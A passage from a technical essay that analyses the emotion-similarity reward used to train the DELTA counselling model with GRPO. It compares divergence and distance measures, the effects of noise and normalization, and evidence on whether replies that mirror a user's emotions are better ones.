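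The result is zero only if $m_k = p_k$ for every emotion in the sum. Those probabilities add up to one, so $m$ assigns zero probability to all other emotions, and $m = p$. The same argument applies to $q$. The divergence is the average of two terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if both terms are zero, which means $p = m = q$. A reply whose emotion distribution differs from the user's therefore has a positive distance and scores below 1.

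For any one user distribution, comparing full distributions tends to reward closer mirroring than comparing single labels does. If the user is mostly sad and partly afraid, a reward for matching the main label would treat any mostly sad reply as a match, whereas this reward also depends on the reply having the right share of fear. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of DELTA, which is to produce emotional expressions that suit the client "without rigid mirroring". Yang and colleagues argue that comparing full distributions encourages such expressions.

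The proof concerns emotion distributions, and many different texts can have the same distribution, so the best reply need not repeat the user's phrases. A model may be unable to produce an exact match. When the user's words, voice and face give different distributions, no reply can match all three.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the two distributions as arrows and measures the angle between them:

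$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is symmetric and still works when some emotions have zero probability. Because probabilities are never negative, it ranges from 0, when the distributions share no emotion, to 1. Only an exact match scores 1, because one list of probabilities must be a multiple of the other and both sum to one.

Under cosine similarity, the four replies score 0.98, 0.68, 0.21 and 0.20. The order is unchanged, but the neutral and comforting replies nearly tie. Moving 0.01 of the comforting reply's probability from neutral to sadness would raise its score to 0.214, above the neutral reply's 0.207. Under Jensen-Shannon similarity, the comforting reply would still score lower after the same change, at 0.22 against 0.26. The classifiers can easily be off by 0.01, so a cosine reward would rank these two replies more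 or less at random.

*MECap-R1* (2025) rewarded a model for describing emotions in captions, using the cosine similarity between its caption and a reference caption. Each caption was represented by coordinates measuring how close it is in meaning to several emotion anchors. Related anchors can give related coordinates, so such a reward may give some credit for a similar but incorrect emotion. Cosine similarity between plain probabilities gives no such credit, because grief and joy are both at right angles to sadness.

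### Positions in emotional space

A measure needs information from outside the two distributions to account for which emotions are close to each other. One source is a psychological model that places each emotion on three axes: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) lists coordinates based on a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian. Sadness is at (−0.63, −0.27, −0.33), fear at (−0.62, 0.82, −0.43), joy at (0.81, 0.51, 0.46) and neutral at the origin.

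If $v_k$ is the position of emotion $k$, the simplest distance between two distributions is the straight line between their average positions:

$$d(p,q) = \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k v_k - \sum_k q_k v_k \Big\rVert$$

This distance is symmetric, works when some probabilities are zero, and cannot exceed the distance between the two emotions that lie farthest apart. Caring is not on the list, so suppose it lies at (0.6, 0, 0.2), which is pleasant and fairly calm. The distances from the user's message to the four replies are then 0.11, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.95. The comforting reply now ranks last by a wide margin because it is pleasant and the user's message is not.

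Averaging loses information, however. A reply that is half joy and half sadness has an average position only 0.16 from neutral, so a bittersweet message counts as almost unemotional. DELTA's eight emotions would be reduced to three coordinates, so many different distributions would land on the same point. An exact match would still receive the top score, but so would any other reply with the same average position. Ye and colleagues use a refined version of this distance in their reward, dividing each axis by its expected spread, but they still compare an average position with a target.

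The coordinates are also rough. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, estimated positions for the 27 GoEmotions emotions from the words in the labelled comments. The results mostly followed the expected pattern, but dominance, the third axis, added little because it correlated at 0.96 with valence. The word-based models used to estimate the positions fitted raters' judgments weakly for the emotions that matter here, with correlations of 0.27 for caring and 0.16 for grief.

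### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, keeps the whole distribution and still takes account of nearness. Imagine the user's probabilities as piles of earth, one for each emotion. The distance is the lowest total cost of reshaping them into the reply's piles, where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit from emotion $i$ to emotion $j$:

$$W(p,q) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = p_i, \;\; \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = q_j$$

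Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$. Zero probabilities cause no problem because they are treated as empty piles. The distance is symmetric if the costs are, and it never exceeds the largest cost. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (Frogner, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the distance as a training objective for classifiers because the usual divergences "treat the output dimensions independently". Its example was a classifier that confuses Siberian huskies with Eskimo dogs, which is a smaller mistake than confusing dogs with cats.

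The costs between emotions have to be chosen. Kadyrgali and colleagues use the Geneva Emotion Wheel, which arranges emotions in a circle. The cost between two emotions is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Sadness and fear are neighbours, with a cost of 0.1. The cost is 0.8 between sadness and happiness, 0.6 between sadness and love, and 0.7 between fear and love. The example here uses love in place of caring. The wheel has no place for neutral, so the example sets the cost between neutral and any other emotion at 0.5. *EMO-RL* (2025) likewise treats neutral as half similar to every emotion in its reward for recognizing emotions in speech.

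The mirroring reply requires moving 0.1 from sadness to fear, which gives a distance of 0.01. The comforting reply requires moving 0.6 from sadness to caring and 0.2 from fear to neutral, which gives $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.46$. The distance is 0.23 for the evenly mixed reply and about 0.41 for the neutral one.

The biggest difficulty is that psychological models disagree about how far apart emotions are. On the wheel, no two different emotions are closer than fear and sadness. In Russell and Mehrabian's coordinates, fear is 1.09 from sadness while neutral is only 0.76 from it, because fear is agitated and sadness is not. Distances could also be based on how raters use the labels. Demszky and colleagues found strong positive correlations between annoyance and anger, joy and excitement, and nervousness and fear. But these correlations measure which emotions readers see in the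 same comment, not whether one emotion is a good response to another.

The technical objections to the Wasserstein distance matter less for a reward than for training a classifier. Frogner and colleagues had to approximate the distance because its exact gradient takes a lot of computation, and *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* showed that estimating it from samples can push training towards the wrong answer. A dialogue reward needs no gradient of the distance, and the classifier supplies the full distributions, so the distance doesn't have to be estimated from samples. With eight emotions, calculating it is a tiny optimization problem.

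### What changes with the measure

| Reply | KL divergence, user to reply | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Cosine similarity | Distance between average positions | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Evenly mixed | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Neutral | 2.76 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Comforting | infinite | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

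For similarities, higher is better; for distances and divergences, lower is.

The order of the last two replies depends on which measure is used and how it is set up. Under the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, they tie at 1.6. Under the Wasserstein distance, their order depends on how far apart the developers place sadness and caring. If they set that distance below 0.5, so that caring is nearer to sadness than neutral is, and reduce the distance between fear and caring by the same amount, the comforting reply ranks above the neutral one about resit dates.

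Such reversals also occur with real data. Kadyrgali and colleagues compared the novel *Anna Karenina* with its 2012 film, and the book *Me Before You* with its film's soundtrack. The *Anna Karenina* pair was more similar by the Wasserstein measure (0.88 against 0.83) but less similar by the Jensen-Shannon measure (0.56 against 0.63). The study had no human ratings to show which order was better.

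Researchers who evaluate classifiers can report several measures, but a reward has to use a single formula. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) reports both divergences, cosine similarity and a correlation for its predictions, and Inoshita and colleagues report KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance beside their main results. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in predicting how annotators disagree, replaced cross-entropy, which is closely related to KL divergence, with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances after an earlier study found that cross-entropy behaved counterintuitively. It used the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. Unlike emotions, these ratings have a natural order, and the gap between two ratings determines how much moving probability from one to the other adds to the distance.

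The mirroring reply's first place is much more robust. Only 0.1 of the probability has to move to turn the user's distribution into the mirroring reply's, compared with 0.45 for the evenly mixed reply and 0.8 for each of the others. Mirroring therefore ranks first under the Wasserstein distance as long as the distance from sadness to fear is less than 4.5 times the smallest distance between any two emotions. All four replies also stay in the same order when the distances between emotions are taken from the Russell and Mehrabian coordinates, with the same invented position for caring.

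All of these measures give their best score to a reply whose emotion distribution equals the user's, so none can rank comfort above an exact echo. Developers could rank comfort higher only by penalizing sadness that stays sadness and not penalizing a move from sadness to caring. The formula for $W$ allows this, but the result would no longer measure similarity. It would reward a particular emotional response to sadness, which someone would have to choose.

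## How the similarity score trains a model

A similarity formula only ranks replies, so a training algorithm has to use the ranking to change the model's parameters. In DELTA, each training step starts with a recording of a client. Several fixed models analyse it and write a summary, and the reply model writes four replies from the summary. Emotion classifiers then score the replies, and the training algorithm, GRPO, uses the scores to adjust the reply model.

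### From a recording to four replies

Yang and colleagues trained on MESC, a dataset of emotional support conversations from *In Treatment*, a television drama about a psychotherapist, so the clients are actors performing a script. MESC provides synchronized video, audio and text, with labels for the client's emotions and the counsellor's strategies. The reward doesn't use the emotion labels or the therapist's scripted replies, because classifiers estimate the emotions and GRPO doesn't need reference answers.

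Suppose the student who failed the exam appears in such a clip. One language model, the "visual cue inquiry agent", generates a question about what can be seen, perhaps whether the student avoids eye contact. Another, the "vocal cue inquiry agent", generates one about the student's voice. Both are copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and neither has access to the recording. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a larger model that accepts video and sound, generates the answers. Two rounds produce four questions and four answers.

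Another copy of Qwen3-8B condenses these answers into a structured summary, $M$, with a format inspired by the mental state examination, which clinicians use to record how a patient looks, speaks and behaves. The reply model, also a Qwen3-8B, receives this summary and the case context $c$, which presumably includes the client's words, and samples four replies from $\pi_\theta(y \mid c, M)$. Training changes only the reply model.

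Yang and colleagues keep the other parts fixed so that the system's perception stays stable while its replies improve. This also prevents the reply model from raising its score by changing how the system perceives the client, so it can only change its own words.

The drawback is that the reply model never sees the emotion distributions that the reward compares its replies with. The summary and the voice classifier's output are produced separately from the same recording, so the summary might describe a trembling voice while the classifier returns happiness. If this happens regularly, the voice part of the reward trains the model to answer descriptions of trembling voices cheerfully. If the mismatch is irregular, the model cannot predict the target and can only learn replies that score well on average.

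### Scoring the replies

The text classifier returns an emotion distribution $p_y$ for each reply. The client gets three distributions $p_u^{(m)}$, one each from the words, the voice and the face, and all of them use the same eight emotions. The Emotion Attunement Score (EAS) is the weighted average of the reply's similarity to each:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_m w_m\left(1 - \sqrt{\text{JSD}\big(p_y,\, p_u^{(m)}\big)}\right)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

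Yang and colleagues set each weight $w_m$ to one third, so the voice and face together count twice as much as the words.

This example treats the four invented replies from the previous section as one group and uses their four emotions in place of DELTA's eight. The student's words again have 0.7 sadness, 0.2 fear and 0.1 neutral. The voice sounds more frightened, with 0.3 sadness, 0.6 fear and 0.1 neutral, while the face is composed, with 0.1 sadness, 0.1 fear and 0.8 neutral.

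| Reply | Similarity to words | Similarity to voice | Similarity to face | EAS | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.66 | +1.31 |
| Evenly mixed | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Comforting | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −1.47 |

The neutral reply about resit dates scores 0.26 on the words alone, and the client's composed face raises its overall score to 0.44. The comforting reply still ranks last because none of the three client emotion distributions gives any weight to caring.

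The differences between the three client distributions also limit the EAS. The distance is 0.367 between words and voice, 0.647 between words and face, and 0.636 between voice and face, for a total of 1.650. By the triangle inequality, a reply's distances to any two of these distributions add up to at least the distance between those two. Adding the three inequalities counts each of the reply's distances twice, so its three distances must total at least half of 1.650, or 0.825. Their average is therefore at least 0.275, and the EAS cannot exceed 0.725.

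When the emotion distributions from the client's words, voice and face differ, a blend can score higher than an exact copy of any one of them. Copying the distribution from the words would score 0.662, from the voice 0.666 and from the face 0.572. A blend of 0.40 sadness, 0.35 fear and 0.25 neutral would score 0.675.

### From scores to updates

In this example, the group's mean reward is 0.466 and its standard deviation is 0.151, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table. Training on these advantages makes the mirroring reply more likely and the comforting one less likely. The ceiling of 0.725 has no effect on the update, because GRPO compares each reply only with other replies to the same client.

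The next table compares GRPO with two other methods on two groups of four replies. The rewards in the second group are twenty times as far apart as those in the first (a standard deviation of 0.224 compared with 0.0112). Only GRPO removes this difference, because it divides by the standard deviation.

| Rewards | REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | PPO with a predicted value of 0.50 | GRPO |
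|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

**REINFORCE**, the simplest policy gradient method, uses the reward minus a baseline $b$ as the advantage. Any baseline that does not depend on the reply leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

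$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline only makes the updates less erratic. The group mean depends slightly on the reply because it includes the reply's own reward. For a group of four, this only shrinks the expected update by a quarter, which a higher learning rate can offset. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, apart from this scaling, GRPO differs from REINFORCE with a baseline only in the division.

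PPO takes its baseline from the value model. If that model predicts 0.50 for the first group, none of the four replies has a negative advantage, but if it predicts 0.55, all four do. An inaccurate value model makes the updates more erratic, but a gap of 0.01 between two rewards is still a gap of 0.01 between their advantages.

Developers often rescale advantages in PPO too, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that they typically do so across a whole batch. Suppose a batch contained just these two groups, with each group's mean already subtracted. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would give the best reply in the first group an advantage of 0.09 and the best in the second 1.90, which preserves the twentyfold difference. Clipping does not restore this difference in GRPO, because it does not depend on the size of the original rewards.

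DELTA's learning rate is $10^{-5}$. Yang and colleagues also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, 64 in DELTA, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor of 128, so the correction is doubled. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA saves memory and restricts the kind of change that training can make. But unlike a KL penalty, it does not penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

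### Can noise drive the training?

The rewards in the first group differ by at most 0.03, which is small compared with the text classifier's distance of about 0.55 from human raters. Some of that error would affect all four replies equally and cancel out, but the rest could easily account for a difference of 0.03.

In a group of four replies, the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. A reply gets this advantage when it scores higher than three equal ones, even if the scores are only 0.501 and 0.500. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group in which every answer is right gives no update, because all the rewards are equal. A similarity reward rarely produces exact ties, so almost every group produces a full-size update, even when a human reader would find the four replies equally good.

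*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as a true value plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the true values account for 10% of the variance in the rewards when their own standard deviation within a group is 0.01, and 98% when it is 0.2. GRPO gives both groups the same weight, even though most of the variance in the first is noise.

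In that study's experiment with a learned preference reward, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. DELTA's reward is much closer to the preference reward, because it gives every reply a fractional score from imperfect classifiers.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme example from recommendation systems, using a reward that depends on how many of 40 people named a recommended item. If only one reply in a group includes a named item, it can receive the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One model trained this way diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble once the researchers controlled the length of its output, so they describe the effect as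 a worst case.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that it adapts the step size to each prompt, and found that it made training more stable on artificial tasks and school mathematics problems. Lambert points out that removing it reduces the weight of difficult questions that the model answers correctly only once or twice, which may be the most useful. Both arguments are strongest when a rare success is genuine, but in a group of consoling replies whose scores differ by 0.01, the best-scoring reply may be no better than the rest. A second DELTA training run without the division would show which effect matters more.

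Random errors in the classifier's scores slow learning but mostly cancel out over thousands of replies, whereas errors that always favour the same phrase add up. For example, if the classifier consistently gives replies containing "terrible" an extra 0.01, GRPO can reinforce that word at full strength wherever the replies are otherwise equally good.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 answers per question, whereas DELTA samples four replies. In a group that small, one unusual reply has a large effect on the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the other replies' advantages.

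### One score for a whole reply

Each reply gets one score for all its tokens. Working out which tokens contributed to that score is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so it doesn't address this problem.

Suppose the mirroring reply reads, "I'm scared for you. Have you told a friend?" Its advantage of +1.31 reinforces the question as much as the opening, even if only "scared" raised the score. Training on many replies partly corrects this. If the question appears equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring replies, its positive and negative updates roughly cancel, while "scared" keeps becoming more likely. But with four replies per client, the question can become much more or less likely by chance before the updates cancel.

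The same advantage changes unlikely tokens more than likely ones. For a token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$, the direct push on its logit is $A(1-p)$. With an advantage of 1.31, the push is 1.05 for a token with probability 0.2 but only 0.013 for one with probability 0.99. Training therefore has the most effect where the model had more than one likely continuation, such as "I'm scared" and "I'm sorry".

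PPO can in principle assign credit more precisely, because its value model predicts the reward again after each token. If the predicted reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after "scared", that word can receive more of the credit. But *DeepSeekMath* points out that a reward given only at the end makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

GRPO as originally published also divides each reply's contribution by its length, so an advantage of +1.34 gives each token 0.067 in a 20-token reply but only 0.017 in an 80-token reply. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that good replies therefore gain more per token when they are short, and bad replies lose less per token when they are long. In its experiments on mathematics, removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation made wrong answers much shorter. DELTA may have the same bias, depending on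 the software that Yang and colleagues used.

Another option is to score parts of an answer separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores each step of a solution, and a counselling system could score each sentence of a reply. With a similarity reward, however, every sentence would have to match the client's emotions. A reply that acknowledges fear in its first sentence and offers comfort in its second would lose reward for the second.

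### What the printed objective leaves out

Yang and colleagues state the goal of training as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, M)}[\,r(y)\,]$$

This objective has no KL penalty and no term for relevance or fluency. A reply written for another client would receive the same reward if it had the same emotion distribution. The model starts out able to write fluent, relevant replies, but the objective doesn't reward it for continuing to do so.

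Training may still have included a KL penalty, although the printed equation does not show one. The equation also leaves out clipping and the comparison within groups, which are both part of GRPO, so it evidently does not describe the full procedure. The original GRPO has a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, and Lambert describes including one as standard. Yang and colleagues refer readers to an online supplement for further implementation details.

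According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, developers usually include a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, because such a model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. They can drop the penalty when a program checks the answers by fixed rules. DELTA's reward comes from learned classifiers, which is a reason to include it. But that reasoning depends on the reward model having been trained on text written by the reference model, and DELTA's text classifier was trained on Reddit comments. Staying close to the reference model would help keep replies fluent and relevant, but would not ensure that the classifier labels them correctly.

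An older experiment shows what can happen without the KL penalty. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on a mixture of rewards, including one for asking questions. Without the penalty, a bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With it, the bots wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. These models were much weaker than Qwen3-8B, and their reward did not compare emotions, but poor text could earn a high reward similarly easily.

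### Other rewards based on similarity

Jaques and colleagues considered about 30 candidate scores, including one for sentiment coherence, which they left out of their final reward. Of the scores that compared the bot with the user, they kept two, which measured shared words and similarity of meaning.

In the final training reward, those two scores and two penalties for repetition each had a weight of 0.15. The user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the bot's sentiment and the bot's questions each had a weight of 0.10.

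The same team's experiments offer little support for rewarding similarity alone. In the 2019 study, the bot trained only on similarity of meaning had the lowest average quality rating of eight bots, 1.93 on a seven-point scale. The bot trained to elicit positive sentiment from users had the highest, 2.47. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error were about 0.3 either way. Also, the lowest-rated bot matched users' meaning rather than their emotions.

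*EchoChat*, the spoken dialogue system that rewards matching the user's state, scores how the reply sounds, whereas DELTA scores only its words. The developers trained its reward model on pairs of good and bad replies, and made some of the bad ones by synthesizing speech in emotional styles that did not fit the user. The model therefore learned what counts as a match from examples, so a calm reply to a frightened user could count as one if the developers labeled it that way. A separate score from 0 to 5 rates whether the content is supportive, coherent and appropriate to the context, so a matching voice alone does not earn the full reward.

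*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) also rewards emotional similarity, but compares the model's speech with a human reference recording instead of with the user. The system synthesizes several spoken versions of the same text, pairs the version most similar to the recording with the least similar one, and trains the model to prefer the first. Because the words are identical, the model can improve only its delivery. The emotion part of the training data contained 21,600 such pairs.

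That system discards any pair whose similarity scores differ by less than a set threshold, so small errors in the emotion measurements are less likely to affect training. GRPO training with a similarity reward could likewise skip groups whose rewards are too close together. With a threshold of 0.05, it would skip the group with rewards from 0.50 to 0.53 and still use the one with rewards from 0.2 to 0.8.

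## Whether an appropriate reply shares the user's emotions

A similarity reward helps users only if replies that are emotionally closer to the user's message are also better replies. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good supporters are attuned to the person they support.
2. Their attunement shows in the emotions their replies express.
3. Those emotions resemble the person's own.
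4. Emotional resemblance therefore measures how appropriate a reply is.

Yang and colleagues cite the psychologists John Gottman and Leslie Greenberg for the view that counselling needs emotional expressions "compatible with the client's current emotional state without rigid mirroring". This view supports the first two premises but not the third, because a calm reply can be compatible with a user's panic without resembling it. Yang and colleagues give no separate argument for resemblance.

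The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Good counsellors usually talk less than their clients, but that doesn't make silence the best reply. Similarly, good replies may share some of the client's emotion without getting better the more they share.

### The case for resemblance

The reward looks most sensible when a reply names the user's feelings. Suppose a model answers the student who failed the exam with "It sounds as though you're scared of telling your parents, and very sad about the result." A classifier will probably return fear and sadness, even though these are the student's emotions, not the writer's. This confusion is useful here because a reply that named the wrong feelings would score lower, so the reward roughly measures whether the model has understood the user. A better classifier that separated the user's emotions from the writer's would remove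 this benefit.

Users do seem to value this kind of acknowledgement. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) examined an AI counsellor in virtual reality and separated the effects of attuned words and copied body language. Attuned words had the clearest effect on ratings of the counsellor's empathy. Copied body language did not directly raise these ratings, although people who received more of it gave higher ones. The researchers suggest that people judged empathy mainly by whether replies expressed support, reflected emotional meaning and addressed what they had disclosed. Of these three qualities, a similarity reward can detect only the reflected emotion.

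Some evidence also supports plain mirroring. *Embodied Empathy* (2026), a study of a therapy system with animated characters, calls it "powerful but fragile". One participant found it engaging when an avatar's mood changed to match their own, while another saw avatars react to messages that contained no emotion. However, the first participant was describing "my avatar", and showing users their own mood is not quite the same as replying to it.

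The reward's other advantage is that it gives credit for partial matches. Suppose a reply first acknowledges the student's feelings and then offers comfort, and the classifier returns 0.35 for sadness, 0.15 for fear, 0.20 for neutral and 0.30 for caring. The reply's similarity to the student's words is 0.54, well above the 0.21 for a reply of pure comfort and the 0.26 for the reply giving the resit dates.

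Bringing a model's replies closer to the user's emotions may therefore improve them, even if a complete match would be bad. Before reinforcement learning, DELTA's Qwen3-8B had an average EAS of only 40 out of 100. A model that far from a match might improve by paying more attention to the client's feelings. Consistent with this, the system's counselling quality rose from 75.89 to 77.31 after GRPO, according to an AI judge that rated single replies for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety.

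### Compatible or identical?

If the reward measured compatibility, every reply that suited the client would score about equally well. Instead, it has its maximum at an exact match, so it keeps favouring closer replies even when the current one is already good:

| Reply | Sadness | Fear | Neutral | Caring | Similarity to the student's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings, then comforts | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
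| Acknowledges feelings, comforts briefly | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Mirrors | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

With these three replies in a group, GRPO would reinforce the mirroring reply, leave the middle one almost unchanged and suppress the one with the most comfort. The formula does not mark the point where attunement becomes rigid mirroring.

DELTA may not match the client's emotions exactly, either because the client's words, voice and face express different emotions or because training ends early. Neither reason has much to do with what suits the client.

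### Do closer replies get better ratings?

Yang and colleagues report "a clear correspondence between EAS and counseling quality across models". Their own figures for models that simply received a prompt, without the DELTA workflow or reinforcement learning, point the other way:

| Model | Counselling quality | EAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.07 | 38.30 |
| GPT-4o | 73.54 | 36.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.32 | 39.72 |
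| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.68 | 38.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.06 | 44.17 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 60.01 | 42.89 |

The two models with the highest EAS have the lowest quality, and the correlation between EAS and quality across all six models is −0.77. An older system built for the same dataset is a more extreme case, with replies closer to the clients' words (55.77) than those of any model in the table but a quality score of only 39.72.

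Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and they differ in much besides emotional tone. It is fairer to compare each model with and without the DELTA workflow, which raised both quality and EAS for five of the six. But the workflow also gives the model more information about the client, which could improve both scores without either causing the other. Mistral was the exception. Yang and colleagues say both its scores fell, but their table shows quality rising from 66.06 to 69.62 while EAS fell from 44.17 to 43.56.

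An older experiment changed emotional distance directly. Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Neural Response Generation*, trained small chatbots on 300,000 pairs of lines from films. They took ratings of 13,915 words for pleasantness, intensity and power, and averaged these to give each sentence a position in emotional space. One chatbot learned to keep this position close to that of the user's message. At each word $y_i$ of the reply, its loss was

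$$L_i = -(1-\lambda)\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) + \lambda\,\hat p(y_i)\,\lVert \bar v_X - \bar v_{Y,i} \rVert$$

The first term makes the chatbot imitate the film dialogue. In the second, $\bar v_X$ is the average position of the user's message, $\bar v_{Y,i}$ is that of the reply so far, and $\hat p(y_i)$ is the predicted probability of the word. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. For another chatbot, the researchers flipped the sign of the second term, so that training increased the distance. A further version favoured emotional words of any kind. Five people then rated 100 replies from each chatbot from 0 to 2:

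| Training | Emotional appropriateness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Smaller emotional distance | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Larger emotional distance | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| More emotion in any direction | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Pushing the chatbot away from the user's emotions raised its appropriateness score as much as pulling it closer did. The 0.02 difference between the two is well within chance for 500 ratings each. If resemblance made replies appropriate, pushing the chatbot away should have lowered its score. Asghar and colleagues conclude that the relationship between a message and its reply is "usually much more subtle". Giving the chatbot the word ratings as extra input, without an emotional loss term, raised appropriateness to 1.01.

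The experiment used a training loss based on word ratings, not a reinforcement learning reward that compares emotion distributions, and its chatbots were very weak by current standards. When told "I wish I was a billionaire", the distance-minimizing chatbot answered "But you work for the casino?" The experiment is more useful as evidence against a simple rule than for predicting how a modern model would behave.

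### What human listeners do

People trying to be empathetic often ask a question. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020) examines 24,856 written dialogues between crowd workers. One worker described a situation linked to one of 32 emotions, and the other was told to respond with empathy. In a hand-labelled sample of 521 listener sentences, 24.38% were questions, 22.46% acknowledged what the speaker had said, 7.87% consoled and 5.37% expressed sympathy. The researchers then trained a classifier to label the rest. In their first reply to sadness or anger, listeners were much more likely to ask a question than to express a similar or opposite emotion.

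This weakens the premise that an appropriate reply shares the user's emotions, though less than one would think from the percentages. When a worker described hearing noises at night, one listener replied, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The acknowledgement and the question are labelled separately, but an emotion classifier would probably detect fear in the reply as a whole.

A reply that only asks a question, such as "What happened in the exam?", scores much lower. Suppose the classifier labels it 0.6 curiosity and 0.4 neutral, and the system counts curiosity as surprise, as the published GoEmotions grouping does. Its similarity to the student's words is then 0.09, lower than for any of the earlier replies, including the one about resit dates. The question may still be the best reply, because the student hasn't yet said what happened.

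But common replies aren't necessarily good ones. The listeners were not trained counsellors, about 77% of the dialogues had at most four turns, and Welivita and Pu did not measure whether speakers felt better.

Xie and Pu (2021), in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, come closer to testing quality. In an example meant only as an illustration, an angry speaker stays angry when the listener matches or reverses the emotion, and calms down when the listener asks a question. They also built a chatbot that chose among 32 emotions and nine other categories, such as questioning and consoling, before writing its reply. Crowd workers sorted its replies into good, okay and bad, and the good ones were mostly questions, acknowledgements and agreement.

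The chatbot may have produced more replies of these kinds, so their number among the good replies doesn't show that they were better than others. A cleaner comparison is between two chatbots trained on the same film subtitles, one with the emotion and intent labels and one without. On three sets of test dialogues, the labels raised the share of good replies by less than one percentage point and lowered the share of bad ones by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

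Research in psychology suggests why sharing an emotion can go wrong. Welivita and Pu summarize *Empathy and compassion* (2014), in which the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki distinguish two responses to suffering. In empathic distress, people resonate with someone's emotion and lose track of whose emotion it is. Compassion is concern for the other person and a motivation to help. Welivita and Pu found occasional signs of distress late in the dialogues. When one speaker described being served a rotten burger, the listener was overcome by disgust and replied about never wanting to eat there again. They warn that such distress can lead the listener to avoid the subject when the emotions are intense and negative.

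The distinction between empathic distress and compassion matters even if a language model feels nothing, because the user still reads the text. "I'm scared for you, and now I'm crying too" expresses empathic distress. The classifier would label a compassionate reply mostly as caring, so the similarity reward ranks it below the distressed one, whereas Singer and Klimecki rank compassion higher.

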